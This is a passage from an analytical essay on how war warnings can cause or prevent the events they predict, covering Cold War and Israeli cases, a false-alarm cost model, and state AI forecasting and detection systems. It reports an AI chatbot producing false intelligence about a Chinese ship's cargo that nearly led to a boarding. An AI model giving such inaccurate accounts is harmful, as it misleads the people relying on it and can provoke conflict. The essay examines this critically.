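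Schaefer thinks the anxieties RYaN encouraged may have helped push Moscow toward disarmament under Gorbachev, which would make RYaN's forecast partly self-defeating. He gives no direct evidence for this guess. Disarmament did not end the program. The KGB's October 1986 report, *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986), opened by noting more activity among NATO's leaders since the Reykjavik summit between Gorbachev and Reagan, as the Americans consulted their allies about the talks. The KGB was still filing monthly reports in April 1989. Its last chairman, Vadim Bakatin, later described RYaN as a kind of window dressing, a series of regular reports that no country was planning to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

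## When do warnings prevent what they warn of, and at what cost?

The American attack that the KGB designed RYaN to detect never came. Few people think RYaN prevented it, but a warning service that had prevented an attack would have much the same record of many alarms and no war. The scholar Avi Shlaim made this point in 1976, writing that successes "may be indistinguishable from failures", and Richard Betts quoted him in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). If analysts predict a war and the attacker cancels it because surprise is lost, the prediction turns out to be false and people trust the analysts less.

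This paradox of warning rewards complacency. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice, a success rate of about 96 percent. Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, argued that nobody can judge warnings by their accuracy alone, without considering the policies they were meant to serve. He also distrusted case studies written after the event, because a historian who starts from a disaster will usually find an ignored warning and has little reason to look for equally convincing warnings that came to nothing. As Grabo wrote in *Warning Intelligence*, "A non-event attracts no attention," so successful warnings are even easier to miss.

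### Israel's false alarm

Israel had two war scares in the year before Egypt and Syria attacked it on 6 October 1973. In November 1972 the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, reported that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had ordered his army to open fire on the Suez Canal at the end of December. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". The chief of staff, David Elazar, accepted the estimate but still wanted to prepare, because he thought Sadat could act illogically. Some ministers complained that Israeli leaders' warlike speeches might inflame the situation. Within weeks, Israel received news that Sadat had put off his plan. The Archives' account mentions no call-up of reserves that might have changed his mind.

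The second scare was more serious. On 24 April 1973 Zeira told Prime Minister Golda Meir about warnings of war within the next month, according to minutes described in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. Military intelligence still thought the chances were slim. Elazar agreed that they were low, but thought they were the highest since 1967. In testimony reported in Ynetnews' *Ex-IDF chief's testimony reveals truth hidden from public*, he said that he had raised the army's readiness at a cost of 60 million shekels over budget. (Israel's currency was then the pound, so the unit is probably a slip.)

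American analysts could not tell what Egypt was doing either. The CIA's *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (1973) found that Egypt's military moves meant little one by one but together could be preparations for an attack, and that they were also part of an effort to put psychological pressure on Israel and the United States. Two weeks later, the CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973) warned that Sadat's campaign of threats could get out of control. He might create such a sense of crisis that doing nothing would seem more dangerous to his hold on power than attacking.

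No attack came in May 1973. The usual explanation in Israel and the West is that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but Israel deterred them by calling up some reserves and taking other precautions. If so, the forecast was self-defeating. But Penney (2012), in the CIA history *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, writes that negotiations had seemingly averted an Egyptian attack.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects the deterrence explanation altogether. Citing minutes of cabinet and general staff meetings, it argues that Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent that spring. The army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. Officials were worried by the arrival of Libyan and Iraqi warplanes in Egypt, because they had assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike deep inside Israel. The government then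 told the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer.

Minutes written at the time are better evidence than memoirs by people who had reputations to defend after October. Elazar's testimony also fits this version fairly well, since he spoke of a war in the summer. If this version is right, no war was coming in May for the 60 million to prevent. But the effect on Elazar's standing depended on what his colleagues believed, and they had seen him spend a great deal of money preparing for a war that did not happen.

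### October

According to a note by Betts, the Israeli command thought an attack less likely in October than it had in May. Elazar complained that after being wrong in May he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, so he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right. Betts heard this privately from Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attack, so the evidence is rather thin for such a famous example. Other evidence is consistent with this account. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* notes that the Egyptian buildup resembled the one in May, which had not led to war. Penney writes that Sadat had "cried wolf" many times in two years, and that American analysts had reasonable grounds to think he was doing so again.

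The official Israeli inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), gave three reasons for the failure, and the false alarm in May was not one of them:

- Military intelligence clung to "the conception", which held that Egypt would not attack without enough air power to cripple Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.
- Zeira had promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way, and the army had based its defense plans on that promise.
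- His analysts explained away numerous warnings by assuming that Egypt was holding an exercise and Syria was preparing to defend itself.

Perhaps the events of May still mattered. The new warplanes had undermined the conception in April, and a quiet summer could easily have restored faith in it, although no document cited here shows that this happened.

Israeli soldiers in the south had a secret list of 14 signs that would show an Egyptian attack was coming. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, none appeared. The KGB's catalog had the opposite fault, since almost anything NATO did could count as a sign.

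Some officers argued for acting without certainty, including Elazar's deputy, Israel Tal, who said a needless call-up would do far less harm than a disaster. On Friday 5 October, Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front (Even 2019, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*), but he did not mobilize the reserves. The commission thought he should have recommended a partial mobilization at the start of that week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even though Egypt's intentions were still unclear. According to Harkabi's *Interlude Complacent Alert*, the delay was partly due to fear that total mobilization would itself lead to escalation.

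At 3:50 on Saturday morning, a telephone call woke Meir with an urgent message from the head of the Mossad. According to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War, October 1973* (2023), his full report, which drew on a highly placed source, raised the estimated likelihood of war from "low probability" to near certainty. The army expected the attack at six in the evening, but it came at about two in the afternoon. Meir ordered a full mobilization and decided against striking first. Elazar later admitted, according to JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*, that the war would have looked different if Israel had called up its reserves a day or two earlier.

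An earlier call-up would have helped Israel fight, but it might not have prevented the war. The CIA had judged in May that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences, to force the great powers to act. That makes Sadat hard to deter, although he still needed surprise to get his army across the canal. *The October 1973 War* (Kipnis, 2023) blames political misjudgment more than faulty intelligence, and quotes Meir telling the public on the evening of the attack, "We were not surprised." If Kipnis is right, the spring alarm explains less of what happened.

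### Publishing the warning

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States tried to prevent the attack by publishing its forecast. In December 2021 The Washington Post reported, citing officials and an intelligence document, that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January the White House said Russia had sent operatives to stage a fake attack on its proxies in eastern Ukraine. On 3 February officials said Moscow might release a film of a staged Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners. The CIA's director also flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person, as The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* recounts.

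Washington meant the disclosures to undercut Russia's pretexts, win over doubtful allies and show Vladimir Putin that he had lost the element of surprise. But if they prevented an invasion, the officials who had predicted one could look foolish. On 15 February, the day before the likely invasion date given in news reports, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman mocked the West for what she called its failed war propaganda. Two days later Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that if Russia did not invade, Washington would be relieved and would gladly accept the criticism. Russia invaded on 24 February.

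The pretexts largely failed. On 18 February, separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine released videos announcing an emergency evacuation, but journalists found from the files that the leaders had recorded them two days earlier. It is unclear how much the disclosures contributed to the failure, since the videos were clumsy enough to fail without them.

The warnings' effect on allies is also hard to separate from the effect of the invasion. Germany halted the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline on 22 February, after Putin recognized the separatist regions, and Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the attack. Months of shared intelligence probably helped them agree so quickly. But French and German officials had doubted the forecast until very late. Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde that French intelligence had thought conquering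 Ukraine would do Russia too much harm. Analysts had reasoned about Sadat in much the same way.

Ukraine had the most to gain from the warning and was also hurt most by it. In January 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. That August he told The Washington Post that warning the public openly would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month, and that Russia would then have taken the country in three days. He ordered general mobilization only on the day of the invasion. But the armed forces moved many aircraft and air-defense launchers shortly before the first missiles landed, which helped the equipment survive.

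The warning did not change Putin's decision, so it looks like another accurate forecast that failed to stop an attack. Nothing public suggests that it provoked the attack, since Russia's troops were already in place. The Cipher Brief uses "Warning Paradox" for cases where the intelligence is right but the policy response is too weak, which is a different problem from a forecast causing what it predicts. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting warnings into successes and failures, and this case supports the argument because the same warning could fail to deter Russia and still help Ukraine's air defenses survive the first day.

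### Forecasts of calm

A forecast of peace can also lead to war. If a state expects no attack, it leaves its border thinly guarded, and a rival that notices has more to gain by attacking.

On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence into Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that the army had long treated Hamas as a limited threat with no interest in a full-scale war, and had expected an early warning if that changed. Zeira had promised the army early warning fifty years before, and the Agranat Commission found that because of his promise the army had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without its reserves. Handel (1977) concluded in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* that an army should plan on getting no warning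 at all.

The New York Times reported in late 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the October 7 attack. They code-named the document, which was about 40 pages long, Jericho Wall and judged the plan to be beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The night before the attack, Hamas fighters activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. The army and the security service later pointed out that this had happened before. Like Egypt's exercises, the activations had become familiar and were usually false alarms.

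Hamas encouraged the forecast of calm. It stayed out of Israel's clashes with another Gaza group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023. The New York Times later reported on minutes of Hamas leaders' meetings that Israeli soldiers had seized in Gaza. According to the minutes, Hamas had avoided major clashes since 2021 to hide its intentions. They also show that it first planned to attack in the autumn of 2022, then waited while it sought help from Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Its leaders cited Israel's political turmoil as one reason to act.

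Hamas had its own reasons for attacking, and the Israeli forecast probably did more to help the attack succeed than to cause it. A stronger guard might still have persuaded Hamas to wait longer or attempt less, but nobody can know.

### What false alarms do

An army that acts on every alarm will often mobilize for nothing, even if its warning system is good. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 2 percent, and the system catches 90 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet months. Over 1,000 months, it would on average catch 18 of 20 attacks and raise 49 false alarms in the 980 quiet months. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27 percent, would be correct.

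If the average chance of an attack is 2 percent a month, the chance is 27 percent after an alarm and 0.2 percent without one. But 2 percent a month would mean an attack about every four years. If the rival attacks about once in 40 years, only about 3.5 percent of the same system's alarms are correct.

Whether to mobilize also depends on the possible losses. Suppose a call-up brings a loss of 1, whether or not an attack follows, and being caught unprepared brings a loss of 10, or 100 if the country's survival is at risk. The table compares the system above with a more sensitive one, which catches 98 percent of attacks and raises false alarms in 20 percent of quiet months.

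| Policy | Call-ups per 100 months | Surprise attacks per 100 months | Total cost if surprise costs 10 | Total cost if surprise costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mobilize | 0 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Follow the first system | 6.7 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 26.7 |
| Follow the nervous system | 21.6 | 0.04 | 22 | 25.6 |
| Stay mobilized | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first system is well worth following, although nearly three in four of its alarms are false. Handel advised vulnerable states like Israel to mobilize when in doubt, even at a very high cost. The nervous warning system does roughly that, and it is slightly better than the first if a surprise attack threatens the country's survival. If an attack would do less damage, it is worse than having no warning system. Betts listed worst-case analysis among the remedies he thought were either impractical or a mixed blessing. Staying mobilized is even more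 expensive, and the table leaves out its effect on the army's later strength. Elazar said he had decided in 1972 to spend money on strengthening the army rather than on daily alertness, because constant alert could leave it weaker if war came years later.

The table also assumes that the rival does not react. Suppose each needless call-up has a 1 percent chance of provoking a war. Switching from the first system to the nervous one would then prevent 0.16 surprise attacks and provoke 0.15 wars per 100 months.

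False alarms also make people less likely to believe later warnings, as may have happened with Elazar's colleagues. Suppose A's leaders think their new system is equally likely to work as described or to be worthless, meaning that it raises alarms just as often but at random. After the first alarm, they put the chance of attack at about 14 percent. If a surprise attack means a loss of 10, they should mobilize whenever the chance is above 10 percent, so they mobilize. After three false alarms in a row, they think the system is probably worthless and put the chance of attack at the next alarm at 9 percent, so they don't mobilize. Their reasoning is correct, but a system that works exactly as described produces three false alarms in a row about 39 percent of the time.

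Successful deterrence makes this worse. If mobilizing persuades the rival to cancel two out of three planned attacks, attacks follow only about 9 percent of the first system's alarms. Leaders who judged the system by that record would stop mobilizing, and the attacks would return, as in the earlier example where no single forecast is correct. If mobilizing instead deters nobody and provokes a war one time in ten when the rival had planned no attack, attacks follow 34 percent of the alarms. By this measure, the system whose alarms provoke wars is nearly four times as accurate as the one whose alarms prevent them, although both detect planned attacks equally well.

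## What do states' forecasting systems do today, and has one triggered action?

The alarm systems in those calculations were hypothetical. Governments publish little about their real ones and almost never release error rates, so outsiders rely on official announcements, press reports and a few accounts by people who worked on the systems.

### Detection, forecasting and simulation

Officials and journalists often describe software as predicting when it only detects. A detection system identifies what is there now, such as missile launchers in a satellite photograph. A forecasting system estimates how likely a future event is. A simulation plays out what might follow from a move, so its output is a conditional forecast, such as "if you mobilize, your rival will too".

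Analysts can check a detection immediately by looking again, but they can check a forecast only when the event happens or the forecast period ends. By then, the forecast may have changed the outcome. Most of a simulation's output can never be checked, because a government makes only one of the moves it has simulated.

| System | Main job | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS (US, from 2007) | Forecasting | News stories, country statistics | Chance of a crisis in a country |
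| ViEWS (Sweden and Norway, from 2017) | Forecasting | Conflict records, data on politics and population | Expected deaths in fighting, by month |
| Raven Sentry (US forces in Afghanistan, 2019–2021) | Forecasting | Past attacks, weather, calendar, satellite images, news | Risk of attack on a particular town |
| GIDE (US, from 2020) | Detection | Radar, satellites and other existing sensors | Alerts about unusual activity |
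| Maven Smart System (US and NATO) | Detection | Satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports | Map of forces and possible targets |
| Ender's Foundry (US, from 2026) | Simulation | Not public | Not public |

### Systems that forecast

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. Software turned millions of news stories into coded records of who did what to whom, and statistical models used these records to forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic or religious violence, domestic political crises and international crises. Sean O'Brien, who managed the program, described it in *Crisis Early Warning and Decision Support* (2010). The early tests covered 29 countries in the area of US Pacific Command, and DARPA wanted forecasts that were at least 80 percent accurate. It also set targets for catching real crises and avoiding false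 alarms, because a model that always forecasts calm can be highly accurate when crises are rare.

The coding scheme behind ICEWS has categories for raising a military alert and for mobilizing armed forces, so if state A mobilizes as a precaution and newspapers report it, the software records a hostile act by A. Any government that feeds such data into its own models will then see a higher risk from A. Grabo's warning officers did the same by hand with indicator lists, but the software does it automatically for every country at once. Nobody has shown that such coding has ever changed a government's estimate of a rival.

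Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run ViEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System. Every month they publish forecasts of how many people will die in fighting, up to three years ahead. Most of the fighting in their data is civil war, so the models have few examples of one state attacking another. The forecasts are public, and no one is required to act on them.

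Raven Sentry was much closer to the people who had to act. Colonel Thomas Spahr's *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the US Army War College's journal, describes how a small American team in Kabul started building the system in 2019, as the United States was withdrawing troops and losing sources of information. The software looked for conditions that had preceded earlier attacks by the Taliban and other insurgents, including the weather and the season. Some insurgents were also attacking the same places their predecessors had attacked in the war against the Soviet Union. The system estimated the risk to particular district and provincial centers so that analysts knew where to look more closely. By October 2020 it was about 70 percent accurate, roughly the same as the human analysts, and much faster. It ended with the American withdrawal in 2021.

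That 70 percent is hard to interpret, because any warning that helped prevent an attack would count as a false alarm. The attacks could also have moved to the next town. Finding out whether either happened would require a record of what each garrison did after each warning.

### Systems that detect

In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then the head of US Northern Command, told reporters about a series of trials called the Global Information Dominance Experiments, or GIDE. The software searched data from the military's existing sensors for changes, such as more cars than usual in a parking lot or a submarine getting ready to leave port. An alert could prompt someone to point a satellite at the place. VanHerck said this could give commanders days of warning instead of hours or minutes, which they could use to move forces into position and offer the president ways to deter an attack. The Pentagon's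 AI office later took over the experiments.

Unlike the KGB's catalog, software that monitors a parking lot every day can learn how many cars are normal. But monitoring more places produces more false alarms. If the software monitors 10,000 places and flags each one only on its most unusual day in a thousand, it will still raise about ten alerts a day when nothing is going on. People have to decide which alerts matter.

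VanHerck's days of warning depend on software detecting submarines leaving port and a person concluding from this that an attack may be coming. If commanders respond by moving forces, the rival's own software will flag the movement. VanHerck was describing experiments and did not say that any alert had led the United States to move forces against a real opponent.

NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir in 2025, and it became fully operational in August 2026. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 by teaching software to recognize objects in drone video. NATO said the system was for combining intelligence, finding targets, following events on the battlefield and planning, none of which is forecasting a rival's decisions.

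Software that quickly finds a rival's mobile missile launchers can make a crisis more dangerous even without forecasting anything, because it gives both sides more reason to strike first. The size of this effect depends on how well the software finds hidden launchers, and neither side will publish that information.

### Project Grant and the push for speed

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, published his memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which set up seven projects. Project Grant, the one closest to warning, is meant to turn deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The public memorandum gives no other detail about it.

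One plausible reading is that software would help choose how to put pressure on a rival and then measure how the rival responds. Deliberately changing the pressure would provide the variation that past records usually lack, but it would also mean experimenting on a nuclear-armed state. The results might also be hard to interpret, since believers in the spiral and deterrence models could still explain the same response in opposite ways.

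Two of the other projects could affect how forecasts reach commanders. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Ender's Foundry is to speed up simulation. Hegseth required a first demonstration of each project within six months and told the department to measure how fast it put AI into use. New commercial models were to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, and a new board could waive any requirement not set by law.

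Hegseth's memorandum told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Oversight has not kept pace. In 2022 the Pentagon put one office in charge of overseeing its responsible use of AI, and by February 2026 that office had filled only three of its ten posts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) takes the figure from a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

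### Chinese tools

Less is publicly known about China's systems. In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that the foreign ministry was already using an early forecasting and simulation system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, partly to judge the risks of investing abroad. Nothing comparable is known about what the Chinese military uses to predict American moves.

Private Chinese firms have said more publicly. One, Jing'an, said on social media that over a few days around the start of February 2026 it located more than 100 US warships and dozens of military aircraft and recorded over 100,000 movements. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American officials and former analysts doubted Chinese firms could penetrate US stealth communications but still worried about the rise of such companies. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident database, *Chinese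 AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026), the firms applied AI to satellite images and other open data, and their posts led the United States to ask for a halt to the distribution of such images.

These firms detect military activity but do not forecast it. If Jing'an's claim is even partly true, anyone who followed its posts could have watched the American buildup against Iran about four weeks before the attack on 28 February. For most of history, only a rival with good spies could see so much, but now a company can sell this information to a third country or a newspaper. Iran may not need to buy it. The AI company Anthropic said in September that it had stopped an Iran-linked user who was building software with its Claude models to track US naval positions from public information. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese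 Ship, CNN Reports* that the user had collected the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, along with searches for commercial satellite images.

Like a leaked warning, better tracking could deter a surprise attack or alarm a frightened state.

### How good are AI forecasts now?

In April 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed recent research, interviewed people in government and industry, and found no AI system that could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints with high accuracy. They thought this was because wars and coups are rare, records of them are patchy, and much depends on individuals, whose decisions may be impulsive. Their example was the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring.

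Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, told reporters that the system drew on more than 5,000 streams of open data in 250 languages (Fortune, 2024). American and British intelligence also predicted the invasion. A single correct forecast, which became famous because it was correct, is little evidence of how often Rhombus's system warns of invasions that never come.

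AI has become much better at general forecasting since then. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025, when Balakrishnan and her colleagues published their judgement.

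Their conclusion is therefore out of date as a description of how well AI forecasts in general. It may still hold for surprise attacks, because the two obstacles they described also defeat human experts, and a machine that matches the experts can share their blind spots. Contest scores don't help much in deciding this. Suppose a government wants a forecast for each of 1,000 months of relations between pairs of rivals, and an attack takes place in two of them. A forecaster who says 0.2 percent every time has an average squared error of 0.0020. One who says 30 percent in five of the months, including both with attacks, and zero in the rest has an average squared error of about 0.0013. The second forecaster would be far more useful to a defense minister, but the difference between their scores would disappear on a leaderboard where most questions are about elections, prices and product launches.

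In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested language models on the Iran war, which was not in the models' training data. They picked 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and Iran's apology to its neighbors in early March. At each one they gave the models only the news that was public by then and asked three to five questions with checkable answers, 42 in all. They added five broader questions to see how the models' answers about the war changed over time.

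Some of the models predicted escalation before any fighting started and gave sensible reasons, such as how much the United States had already spent on moving its forces. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics, especially when several governments were signaling to each other at once. At first they tended to predict a short war, but their forecasts shifted toward a long war of attrition as the news came in.

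The experiment cannot show whether these models can warn of war, because all 11 moments come from a crisis that became one, and the researchers chose them knowing they were turning points. A model that always expects escalation would do well on the early moments. A test of warning would also have to include crises that ended without war, such as the Israeli scare of May 1973. Li and colleagues did not intend the study as a test of forecasting skill, and they warn against military use. The weakness they found in political signaling matters most for self-fulfilling forecasts, which depend on how a rival will interpret a move.

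### AI in the war with Iran

According to public accounts, the US military used AI in that war mostly for targeting. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* reports that Claude was central to the opening American strikes. The Decoder reports that the military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note identifying one of them as a school. The strike on that school, in Minab, killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

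People disagree about how much the software contributed to the school strike in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to check its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Software that proposes targets faster will require more of these people, unless commanders accept targets that nobody has checked.

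None of these tools decided whether to go to war, and no official has attributed the forecast of retaliation in Rubio's account to a machine.

### The Chinese ship

That spring, during the war, an intelligence report circulated through the US military. It contained a false claim, produced by an AI chatbot, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship.

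CNN made this public on 18 September 2026 in a story by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their sources were four anonymous people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had originated with the command's Pacific branch. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with open sources and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

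Military aircraft were already in the air when officials went back to the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the operation. Two of the four sources said armed personnel were by then preparing to board. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Several things are still unknown:

- CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools were mostly copies of the commercial ones "wearing lipstick".
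- Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).
- A defense official told Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. That neither confirms nor denies the story.
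- The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage, without giving a source.

The follow-up coverage in September all goes back to the same four people and contains no official finding. Two days later, Chinese state media published *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), which quotes Chinese analysts calling for safeguards but includes no government statement. The episode is fairly credible because the four sources agree on the outline, but the claim that it "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious quarrel with China, but states have seized each other's cargo before without fighting over it.

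### From output to action

The report that the ship was carrying nuclear components was a false detection. No American response could have made it true, whereas a response to a forecast of attack can provoke the attack. A violent boarding might still have helped to fulfill someone else's forecast of conflict with China.

The incident does show how quickly a machine's output can lead to action. In the chain from data to outcome described at the beginning, the military had gone through the first four steps, from collecting data to acting on it, before anyone checked the second. Reformatting the chatbot's answer as an ordinary report seems to have been a large part of the problem. People tend to have some doubt about a chatbot's reply on a screen, but commanders were reading a document that looked like every other intelligence report. The KGB's London cable about Greenham Common had similarly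 presented a newspaper story as intelligence.

Speed made this more likely. Analysts were under pressure to use AI to send out reports faster, according to TechSpot. CNN's sources said that different parts of the military used different tools, with no common standard for checking their output, and that comparable errors had happened before. The number of those errors and the number of accurate AI-assisted reports are not public, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. The military has since made chatbots easier to get, adding ChatGPT and Grok to Gemini on its own AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

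The officials were able to stop the operation because they had the intelligence on the manifest and could see that it did not match the report. If the report had instead put the chance of a Chinese attack within a week at 60 percent, officials checking it would have found troop movements, speeches and intercepts that might well be consistent with either 60 percent or 5 percent. Many people would have called the forecast reasonable, and the aircraft might have stayed in the air.

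### Has an AI forecast caused what it predicted?

None of the public accounts of these systems includes a case in which an AI forecast caused the event it predicted. The Chinese ship is the closest case, but the output there was not a forecast, and the operation stopped before any clash.

This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because most of the relevant systems are secret. Even the ship incident took months to become public, through leaks. Such a case would also be hard to recognize, since the government would count it as a correct warning and its contractors would advertise it as one.

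A better reason to think such cases have been rare so far is that forecasting systems have had little connection to military action between states. Aid workers and academics read ViEWS, and Raven Sentry warned of insurgent attacks on towns. Systems directly connected to action, like Maven, mostly detect rather than forecast. GIDE was an attempt to connect forecasting to action, and Project Grant may be another.

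Chatbots remove much of the separation between reporting facts and forecasting, though no one planned this. An analyst can ask one what a ship is carrying, then ask whether China is about to intervene in the war, and turn both answers into reports in the same official format, even though only the answer about the cargo can be checked against a manifest.

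## Does it matter that the forecast comes from a machine?

People can raise false alarms without software. In 1967 a false report from intelligence officers began the crisis that led to the Six-Day War, and in the 1980s KGB officers alarmed their headquarters by passing on stories from British newspapers. A machine's forecast passes through the same steps as a human warning, so its origin matters only if it makes leaders or their rivals behave differently. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reviewed the arguments about AI and nuclear weapons and concluded that AI is too new in that field to support even a weak empirical claim. For now, researchers have only reasoning, experiments on people, and games between language models.

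### Less time between warning and action

*The Machine Beneath*, by three American officers (Price, Walker and Wiley 2018), describes a fictional war that begins when a Vietnamese fishing boat and a Chinese ship collide. The United States and China each have an AI system that advises their leaders and cannot fire weapons, but China lets its system raise the readiness of its logistics, cyber and space forces automatically. Twelve minutes after the collision, the American system reports these preparations. It soon advises a show of force, which the Chinese system interprets as preparation for an attack. Chinese leaders approve a first strike 45 minutes after the collision, and a limited nuclear exchange follows.

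In this story human leaders approve every attack, so keeping a person in charge does not prevent the war. But the plot depends on the Chinese leaders deciding in about five minutes. In July 1914 the czar hesitated for a day over general mobilization, which gave Germany's chancellor some time to press Austria for a settlement, though not enough.

Horowitz thinks AI could also speed up conventional war so much that governments fear losing before they can decide anything. They might then plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or give local commanders authority to fire. Rubio said Iran had already delegated orders to retaliate, though nobody has suggested that AI was the reason.

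Software can also reduce the number of people who could notice a mistake. During the false Soviet missile alarm of September 1983, duty officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz worries that a government that trusted its software completely would no longer employ someone like Petrov. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an American unit that used the Maven system to do targeting work with 20 people. A comparable cell in the 2003 Iraq war had needed more than 2,000.

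On the other hand, faster detection can give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 10 minutes to confirm the launch. Software that confirms it in one minute leaves leaders 29 minutes to decide instead of 20. Horowitz thinks this could ease the pressure to launch on a false warning. Leaders gain time in this case because the missile's arrival sets the deadline. When a rival is mobilizing, there is no fixed deadline, and leaders who get the forecast sooner may just act sooner.

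Horowitz expects governments to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a state with little to gain from striking first could reasonably wait even after a fairly alarming warning.

### A number nobody can question

A minister who doubts a human analyst can ask which report was persuasive and what evidence would change the estimate. Even the people who built a complex forecasting program may be unable to answer those questions about its forecasts. Price and colleagues describe a hedge fund, the Man Group, that at first quarantined a trading program because its engineers could not explain the trades. The fund adopted the software widely after test runs kept making money, though it had no method for explaining every decision. That was reasonable because a trading program gets constant results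 from the market, whereas a program that forecasts war between two particular states may get one clear result in a generation.

Language models can produce fluent explanations of their forecasts. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect leaders to mistake this fluency for reasoned judgment and defer to it. They also worry that leaders will use the machine to escape responsibility for a decision to go to war. Their claim that such models never deliberate is hard to defend now that AI systems are proving difficult theorems, but a model's explanation may still not describe how it arrived at the forecast.

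Human explanations can be unreliable too, and software is easier to experiment on. An analyst can rerun a model without one intercepted message and see how far the forecast moves, but a person can't forget a message on request. The risk is greatest when leaders see only the number, as with the KGB's score out of 100.

### When both sides use similar software

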